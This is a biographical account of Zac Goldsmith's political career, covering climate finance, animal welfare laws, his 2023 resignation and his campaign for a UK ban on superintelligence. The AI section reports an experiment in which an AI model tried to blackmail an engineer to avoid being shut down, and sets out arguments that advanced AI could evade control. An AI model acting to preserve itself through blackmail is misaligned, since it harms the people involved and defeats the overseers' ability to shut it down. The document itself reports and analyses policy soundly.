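His broader claim that Britain had real influence has independent support. In its 2024 review, *UK aid's international climate finance commitments*, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), the official aid watchdog, judged that the country had "a legitimate claim to climate leadership" and more influence than its funding alone would explain. ICAI credited this to the UK's conduct at COP26, its domestic climate laws and its early funding pledge. In 2019 the government had pledged at least £11.6 billion over the five financial years to 2025-26 for international climate finance, which is aid that helps developing countries cut emissions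 or adapt to climate change. At least £3 billion of it was for protecting and restoring nature, including £1.5 billion for forests.

### Animal welfare laws

Goldsmith was at Defra when the government produced its Action Plan for Animal Welfare in 2021, and he wrote that, as the minister responsible, he had turned it "bit by bit, into law". His list of laws is broadly accurate, but other people did much of the work. The Animal Welfare (Sentencing) Act 2021, which raised the maximum sentence for cruelty from six months to five years, and the Glue Traps (Offences) Act 2022 both began as backbenchers' bills with government support. Parliament had passed the ivory trade ban in 2018, before he became a minister, and his government brought it into force and later extended it. The law recognising animals as sentient was the government's own bill.

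The largest failure was the Kept Animals Bill, which would have ended the export of live animals for slaughter, restricted the keeping of primates as pets and tackled puppy smuggling. Sunak's government dropped it in May 2023. This especially angered Goldsmith because Sunak, before taking office, had used him to assure Conservative members that the plan would go ahead.

Goldsmith was right that the government had broken its promise on the bill, but he was too pessimistic about the measures in it. Ministers said they would pass the main ones separately, and they did pass some. Parliament banned live exports for slaughter in 2024, while Sunak was still prime minister. It had also passed a ban on trade in detached shark fins in the week Goldsmith resigned. The Commons supported a ban on importing hunting trophies, another promise he accused Sunak of abandoning, but it ran out of time in the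 Lords.

### The Privileges Committee report

In 2022 and 2023 the Commons Privileges Committee investigated whether Johnson had deliberately misled MPs about parties in Downing Street during the Covid-19 lockdowns, and concluded that he had. On 29 June 2023, two weeks after publishing that finding, the committee issued a second report, on politicians who had attacked it during the investigation.

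An annex to the House of Commons Committee of Privileges' *Co-ordinated campaign of interference in the work of the Privileges Committee* (2023) quotes seven MPs and Goldsmith. On 9 June he shared a tweet that called the inquiry a witch hunt and a kangaroo court. He added "Exactly this" and wrote that there was "only ever going to be one outcome" and that the evidence was "totally irrelevant to it". He was the only serving minister on the list, as The Spectator's *Zac Goldsmith quits with personal attack on Sunak* (2023) reported.

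The committee accepted that politicians could criticise it by objecting to its members, voting against an inquiry, sending in evidence, or attacking the final report after publication. It complained about politicians who attacked its integrity during an inquiry, when it could not reply. It said the pressure had not changed its findings but had raised "significant security concerns" for its members. It asked the Commons to declare that such attacks could themselves be a contempt of Parliament, and left any further action to MPs.

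MPs debated and approved the report on 10 July (OnLondon, *MPs approve report criticising London Tories over Boris Johnson ‘partygate’ probe*). The Conservative MP Laura Farris read out two older tweets by Goldsmith, from July and August 2022. In one he called the inquiry "clearly rigged" and "an obscene abuse of power". Farris, who had briefly sat on the committee at the time, said it had only asked Downing Street for documents by then. She added that three of its Conservative members had helped to clear Johnson in 2021 over a holiday in Mustique, so Goldsmith had no grounds to assume they would convict. Goldsmith was a minister when he posted both tweets and the retweet in the annex. Farris's speech (Parallel Parliament, *Privileges Committee Special Report Debate*, 2023) makes the case against him harder to dismiss than that single retweet does.

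The evidence for the word "co-ordinated" is weaker. According to Parallel Parliament, Jacob Rees-Mogg, whom the committee had also criticised, told MPs there was no evidence of co-ordination. The committee's best evidence was a campaign by the website Conservative Post, whose template produced more than 600 emails urging the committee's Conservative members to step down. The committee linked two other peers, Lord Cruddas and Lord Greenhalgh, to those emails, but did not link Goldsmith to them.

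### Two accounts of the resignation

Downing Street asked Goldsmith to apologise on the afternoon the report came out, and said publicly that Sunak still had confidence in him. He resigned the next morning, 30 June.

His letter did not mention the committee. He wrote that he had stayed on under Sunak to guard recent progress but had "struggled even to hold the line". He said Britain had "visibly stepped off the world stage" and that Sunak had apparently gone to a media baron's party the week before instead of an important environmental summit in Paris. He thought the problem was that Sunak was "simply uninterested" in the environment, not that the government was hostile to it. Officials had taken the hint, he wrote, which caused "a kind of paralysis".

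Sunak gave a different reason in his reply. "You were asked to apologise," he wrote, because the comments about the committee were "incompatible with your position as a minister of the crown", and Goldsmith had "decided to take a different course". He also defended Britain's record on net zero, the target of adding no more greenhouse gas to the atmosphere than is removed, and said the country was "going far beyond other countries", according to PoliticsHome's *Zac Goldsmith Quits Government Saying Rishi Sunak Is "Uninterested" In Environment*.

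Goldsmith then accused Downing Street of misleading journalists. *Tory civil war burning* (Blewett, 2023) quotes a statement in which he said he was "happy to apologise" for sharing his views publicly while a minister, and that No 10 had told him he would not be sacked if he apologised. He did not withdraw what he had said about the inquiry. He told reporters that his departure had been a "long time coming", The Independent reported.

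Farris called the environmental explanation "somewhat unconvincing" and thought Goldsmith was offended at being asked to apologise. Andrea Leadsom, a former Conservative environment secretary, said it was "flat wrong" that Sunak did not care about the environment. Olney said that Sunak should have sacked Goldsmith the day before and that the resignation confirmed the government's indifference to the environment.

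The two men disagreed about less than it seemed. Both said that Downing Street had asked for an apology, and on Goldsmith's account giving one would have saved his job. He could have apologised on Thursday and stayed, but he offered the apology on Friday, after resigning, which makes it hard to believe the timing was a coincidence. Still, his complaints were detailed and recent, and he had cared about these subjects for 25 years. The most likely explanation is that he already wanted to leave over the environment and the committee's report determined when he did.

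### Was he right about climate finance?

The letter's most serious charge was that the government had "effectively abandoned" the £11.6 billion pledge. Goldsmith wrote that it had avoided admitting this only because the last year of spending fell after the next general election. The government denied that it would miss the target. But Climate Home News' *Aid watchdog questions UK’s climate finance accounting* reported that civil servants had warned of "material risks" to the target in confidential documents that emerged in a court case.

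A few months after he left, the government kept the target and changed what counted towards it. ICAI identified four changes:

- £746 million from counting part of Britain's general contributions to development banks
- £497 million from counting 30 per cent of humanitarian programmes in the countries most vulnerable to climate change
- £266 million from a new calculation for British International Investment, the state-owned company that invests in developing countries
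- £215 million from searching existing aid programmes for any that might qualify

Together they came to about £1.7 billion. ICAI found that the government needed them to reach the target and that they "moved the goalposts" without providing extra money for developing countries. Outside experts and organisations also told ICAI that trust in British climate leadership had fallen, as Goldsmith had warned it would.

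The final figures appeared in October 2026 in *UK relied on £2bn of ‘questionable accounting’ to hit its climate-aid goal* (Gabbatiss, 2026). Gabbatiss used freedom-of-information requests to establish that Britain had counted £12.8 billion in climate aid over the five years, including about £2.1 billion from the accounting changes. Without those changes, the total would have been about £10.7 billion, £924 million short of the goal.

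Under the rules in force when Goldsmith wrote, Britain missed the target by about 8 per cent. That broke the promise, but a government that had really abandoned the pledge would have missed by much more. He was right that the hardest part would fall to the next government. Labour took office in July 2024, kept both the target and the new accounting, and oversaw a record £4 billion of climate spending in the final year. Climate aid over the whole period supported at least 493 projects, funds and institutions, according to *How the UK spent more than £11.6bn on climate aid since 2021* (Gabbatiss, 2026).

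Sunak was only partly to blame for the delay. The original plans already scheduled 53 per cent of the spending for the last two years, and by early 2024 that share had risen only to 55 per cent. The aid budget that funded it fell from 0.7 to about 0.5 per cent of national income in 2021, when Johnson was prime minister, Sunak was chancellor and Goldsmith was a minister in the department that managed most of it. By 2022, the government was also spending 29 per cent of all aid on asylum seekers and refugees inside Britain. Goldsmith mentioned neither the cut nor the refugee spending in his letter.

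### On the back benches

Goldsmith kept his seat in the Lords and continued to work on wildlife and forests. He campaigned for new buildings to include nesting places for swifts, whose numbers have fallen sharply. Swifts nest in gaps in old buildings, and modern houses don't have these gaps. According to Parallel Parliament, he supported the government's insulation scheme but told peers that insulating older homes was making the problem worse by sealing the remaining gaps. The usual remedy is a hollow brick that costs little and needs no upkeep.

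He had to learn how to do this without a department's support. He once apologised to the Conservative minister in the Lords for surprising her with an amendment, explaining that he was "a newbie on the Back Benches" and had shown the wording to the Secretary of State. Another of his amendments, supported by peers from other parties, called for a review of forest-risk commodities, which are products such as palm oil whose production can drive deforestation. His speeches on both amendments are on TheyWorkForYou.

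He was often more optimistic about forests than other campaigners. After a visit to Indonesia, he told the Lords that the country had brought deforestation under control and "broken the link" between forest loss and palm oil. He said in a speech included in Parallel Parliament's *All 41 Debates between Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park and Baroness Jones* that Indonesia did not get the credit it deserved and that its example proved other forest countries could do the same.

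Goldsmith had ended his resignation letter by warning that voters cared about nature and that the gap between them and the Conservatives would grow if the party did not respond. The Conservatives lost the July 2024 general election heavily, though the economy and the health service mattered far more than nature to most voters. He stayed in the party, and TheyWorkForYou's *Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park* still listed him as a Conservative peer in 2026.

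## Calling for a ban on superintelligence, 2025 to 2026

The earliest public sign of Goldsmith's concern about AI came on 11 November 2025, more than two years after he left government, when ControlAI (2025) announced that he had become the 90th UK politician to back its campaign. The group lobbies legislators to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Within ten months he had gone from signing a general call for regulation to endorsing a bill that would criminalise developing superintelligence.

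The campaign's main concern is that advanced AI could escape human control and cause human extinction. People who share this concern about superintelligence argue that a system far more capable than its makers could stop them from switching it off, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to make such a system do what people want.

### From regulation to prohibition

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is milder than the group's own aims and does not commit signatories to a ban. Signatories warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", but praise specialised AI for science and medicine. They ask only that Britain keep Labour's 2024 manifesto promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

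Goldsmith wanted a ban on superintelligence. In December, when the list of supporters had passed 100, he said senior figures in AI were "blowing the whistle" while governments were "miles behind the AI companies". CARE's *Parliamentarians call for AI regulation* also quotes him as saying Britain should champion an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence "until we know what we are dealing with and how to contain it". City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* named him and Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, as leaders of the campaign.

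The supporters included members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures as well as Westminster. Goldsmith overstated his case when he complained that companies faced "virtually no regulation". The government replied that existing rules already covered AI, and data protection and equality law do apply to it. But those laws mostly deal with how people use AI. Goldsmith was concerned about the lack of rules for companies building the most powerful models, and Labour had not produced the law it had promised on them.

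### The speech of 8 January 2026

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a fellow Conservative, secured a short Lords debate on AI after the head of MI5 warned of systems that "may evade human oversight and control". It took place in Grand Committee, where peers debate away from the main chamber and do not vote. Fairfax thanked ControlAI for its support with his speech, and Labour's Baroness Ritchie thanked the group for briefings (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

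Goldsmith spoke for about three minutes. He accepted AI's "transformative potential", especially in medicine, and then argued mostly from authority. He said it would be "mad" to ignore a warning of extinction from people who had built the technology and won Nobel Prizes and Turing Awards (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026).

One of his examples was a statement by "hundreds of AI experts" that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its signatories include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The other was a letter calling for a moratorium on the next generation of AI, signed by Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

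Both date from 2023, though Goldsmith used the word "recently" for the extinction statement. The Musk letter called for a pause of at least six months on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The leading companies did not pause, and by January 2026 they had long since released the models the letter was meant to delay. Goldsmith called the signatories "the architects of this brave new world", which is a fair description of Hinton and Altman but not really of Wozniak.

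Neither text calls for a ban on superintelligence, which is a bigger weakness. Altman could sign the extinction statement and keep building more powerful systems without contradicting it. Goldsmith could have cited a better source, a joint statement that did call for a ban and that, by ControlAI's account, had passed 100,000 signatures the previous November.

He then turned to how little anyone understands about existing systems, quoting Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that "maybe" they understood 3 per cent of how AI works. Goldsmith did not say where or when Amodei made the remark, and the figure sounds like a guess, though the argument does not depend on it. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, had made the point more clearly a few minutes earlier, saying that developers grow modern AI systems instead of assembling them piece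 by piece like a machine, so even they do not understand what they have made.

Goldsmith said that an Anthropic system had tried to blackmail an engineer when told that it would be shut down, and called this a "glimpse of what losing control looks like". Testers had constructed the fictional scenario in which this happened, as he partly acknowledged by saying "in an experiment". It is therefore evidence of how a model may behave under pressure, not of a real loss of control.

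He asked the government to acknowledge the existential risk and to support prohibiting the development of superintelligence "unless and until we know how it can be controlled". In the debate, Ritchie quoted a similar-sounding statement from OpenAI that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them. That statement covers only deployment, so it would leave a company free to build and test such a system before knowing how to control it, which Goldsmith wanted to prohibit. He did not say who would decide that his condition had been met, or on what evidence.

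His last argument was about enforcement. The most advanced AI depends on cutting-edge chips, which manufacturers can make only with scarce lithography machines, the equipment that prints circuits onto silicon. Companies install the chips in huge data centres, some of them in Britain. Goldsmith suggested that governments could monitor and control AI at these "choke points". He asked who should have access to the chips, and whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms like those in nuclear power plants.

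This was the most practical part of the speech, though he framed it as questions and said he did not "pretend to be an expert on this subject". The Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed something similar to the shutdown idea. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, he tried to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that ministers could, as a last resort, order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency.

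Lord Leong, replying for the government, mentioned Goldsmith only to agree with him about AI's advantages, and did not say whether the government would support a prohibition. He said that some experts thought human-level AI could arrive by 2030, that nobody could be sure, and that without a shared scientific understanding governments risked "underreacting to threats or overcorrecting against innovation". He pointed to the government's AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced models and had tested more than 30 of them. The government was backing the institute's project to distribute up to £15 million for research on keeping AI controllable.

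Leong mainly argued that most AI "should be regulated at the point of use", by each field's existing regulators. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether that gave the developers of general-purpose AI "a free pass". Leong answered that AI had many layers, from infrastructure to models, and that the government was still working out which to regulate.

### The Artificial Superintelligence Bill

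Sobel introduced a bill in the Commons on 8 September 2026 to ban superintelligence. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives backbenchers a few minutes to argue for their own legislation. ControlAI had written the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The government declined to back it, though Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were "exploring" narrower action on risks to national security.

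Three days later Goldsmith and more than 70 other MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. They asked him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers, the former Labour shadow chancellor John McDonnell and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). The government repeated that the bill was not the right approach.

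Goldsmith also tabled a written question that day, HL3440, asking what discussions the government was holding with other countries about "an international regulatory approach to minimise the dangers of superintelligent artificial intelligence". Lord Wood of Anfield answered on 28 September for the Foreign Office, Goldsmith's old department. In his reply, published in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Wood said that the AI Security Institute shared information on capabilities and risks with its foreign counterparts, and that Britain chaired an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI. He restated the policy of regulating most AI at the point of use. He did not mention superintelligence or identify any talks about regulating it, so there appear to have been none to report.

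The bill goes a long way beyond the statement Goldsmith had signed in 2025. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the group's published draft, defines superintelligence by the threat it poses to the state. It covers any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. The draft would:

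- make it an offence to develop such a system, whether intentionally or recklessly, or to deploy or operate one
- ban automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI without a person approving each main stage
- make developers take precautions against improving four "precursor" skills: hacking, harmful manipulation of people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology
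- make large suppliers of computing power record who uses it and for what
- let ministers order inspections and suspend dangerous work
- oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban

Individuals could go to prison for life for the main offences. Companies could face fines of £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and courts would normally have to order the destruction of the models involved.

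Goldsmith wanted a prohibition "unless and until" people know how to control superintelligence, but the draft is stricter in that it contains no procedure for lifting the ban once they do. Courts would also have to disregard precautions meant to manage a superintelligent system's risks, as opposed to precautions against creating one. Parliament would have to change the law before anyone could build even a system shown to be controllable.

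Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, on Friday 13 November. It is unclear whether MPs reached it. Bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule have low priority on the days set aside for backbenchers' legislation, and according to Parallel Parliament they seldom progress without a high place on the day's agenda or unanimous consent. The government opposed Sobel's bill, so it had little chance of becoming law. Before introducing it, Sobel had argued that it would at least force the government to confront the threat.

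### Arguments over a ban

A criminal law needs a clear definition, and superintelligence is hard to define. In the January debate Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister who supports ControlAI's statement, said that governments, companies and researchers could not even agree on the meaning of "artificial general intelligence", usually taken to mean human-level AI. He thought regulation would always lag without an agreed international definition. ControlAI has used several definitions of superintelligence. On social media it has described AI "vastly smarter than humans", while Sobel's data-centre amendment refers to systems that can compromise national security, escape oversight and upset international stability.

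Under the draft bill, a system qualifies as superintelligent based on what it could do to the state, which avoids the difficulty of measuring intelligence. The draft also covers precursor skills, so that regulators can identify such a system before it overpowers the police. However, this could extend the ban to existing AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects to a comparable bill in the United States on the grounds that AI already in use has the traits it would ban.

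The British draft similarly would not outlaw every model that can hack, but it treats work designed to make a model better at breaking into computers autonomously as helping to develop superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. A company that trained a model to find weaknesses so that the company could fix them might be committing a serious crime. ControlAI calls its approach "surgical", but it could affect more current research than that word suggests.

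This also weakens the usual reply to worries about lost benefits. Sobel argued in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that a law aimed at the most powerful systems would let "specialised and tool-like AI development thrive". That is plausible for a model that reads medical scans, but less so for general-purpose models, because the programming skill that helps a model write hospital software can also help it attack that software. The draft would require developers to manage skills that carry over from useful tasks to harmful ones.

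Another objection is that developers would leave. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, said she understood the fear that "technology will simply go elsewhere", but she still wanted a legal framework. She suggested copying the Warnock report of 1984, which led to Britain's 14-day limit on research with human embryos. That limit has lasted for 40 years even though the science was global. AI may be a harder case, because the commercial and military rewards for getting ahead are much larger. Leong also pointed out that American companies already provide most of the leading models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but a ban in Britain alone would not apply to most of the companies Goldsmith was worried about.

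Supporters accept this, and see a British ban as a first step. In a guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, they argued that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban. The argument works only if governments believe that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. A government that expected to control it, or feared that a rival would, might prefer to race. Goldsmith's emphasis on an international agreement, and on chips that come from only a few suppliers, at least addresses the risk of such a race.

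The government's preference for regulating uses makes sense for harms that come from a particular use, such as a biased system for choosing job applicants, but less sense for the danger Goldsmith described. If a system could escape control during development, a regulator who stepped in when a bank or hospital began using it would be too late. The AI Security Institute examines models earlier, but according to the RUSI commentary, it depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, ControlAI's chief executive, Miotti (2026), argued that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

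Some critics doubt the danger itself. Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, said in the January debate that there was "a great deal of hype" about human-level AI, and that growing numbers of experts thought language models would never reach it without some kind of physical body. Philip Ball goes further in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calling the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the AI industry. This is awkward for Goldsmith, who relied heavily on the word of AI executives. But commercial motives cannot explain all the warnings, since Clement-Jones cited similar ones from the academics Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the one that prompted the debate came from MI5.

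### Burnham's statement on human control

Burnham took a much stronger position on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He said that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always retain control over AI. His main worry, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI with little or no human involvement. He called this "a dangerous tipping point".

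He promised to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency and to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The compact would be based on four guardrails: that AI does what people want and they can step in when it goes wrong, that developers are open about risks and incidents, that independent experts can check their work, and that AI serves the public good. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

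| What Goldsmith had asked for | What Burnham announced |
|---|---|
| Acknowledgement of an existential risk | Warnings of "huge risks" and a tipping point, without mentioning extinction |
| A ban on developing superintelligence until people know how to control it | A principle that humans must stay in control, but no ban |
| An international agreement to prohibit it | An international agreement on four guardrails |
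| Answers on access to chips and emergency shutdown of data centres | Cyber security rules for data centres, but no shutdown mechanism or limits on chips |

The two men were fairly close on diplomacy, since Burnham planned to use the G20 presidency much as proposed in the September letter. They differed mainly over developers who cannot guarantee control. Goldsmith's proposal would require them to stop. Burnham asked companies to be "transparent and responsible" and offered them the AI Security Institute's help, but announced no penalty for going ahead without that guarantee. If he meant literally that humans must always retain control, his principle would rule out building a system that nobody could control, which is most of what Goldsmith wanted, but he had not yet proposed to put that principle into law.

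Burnham attributed his concern to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. He also cited a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said AI tools had probably enabled. His office's account mentions neither Goldsmith nor the September letter.
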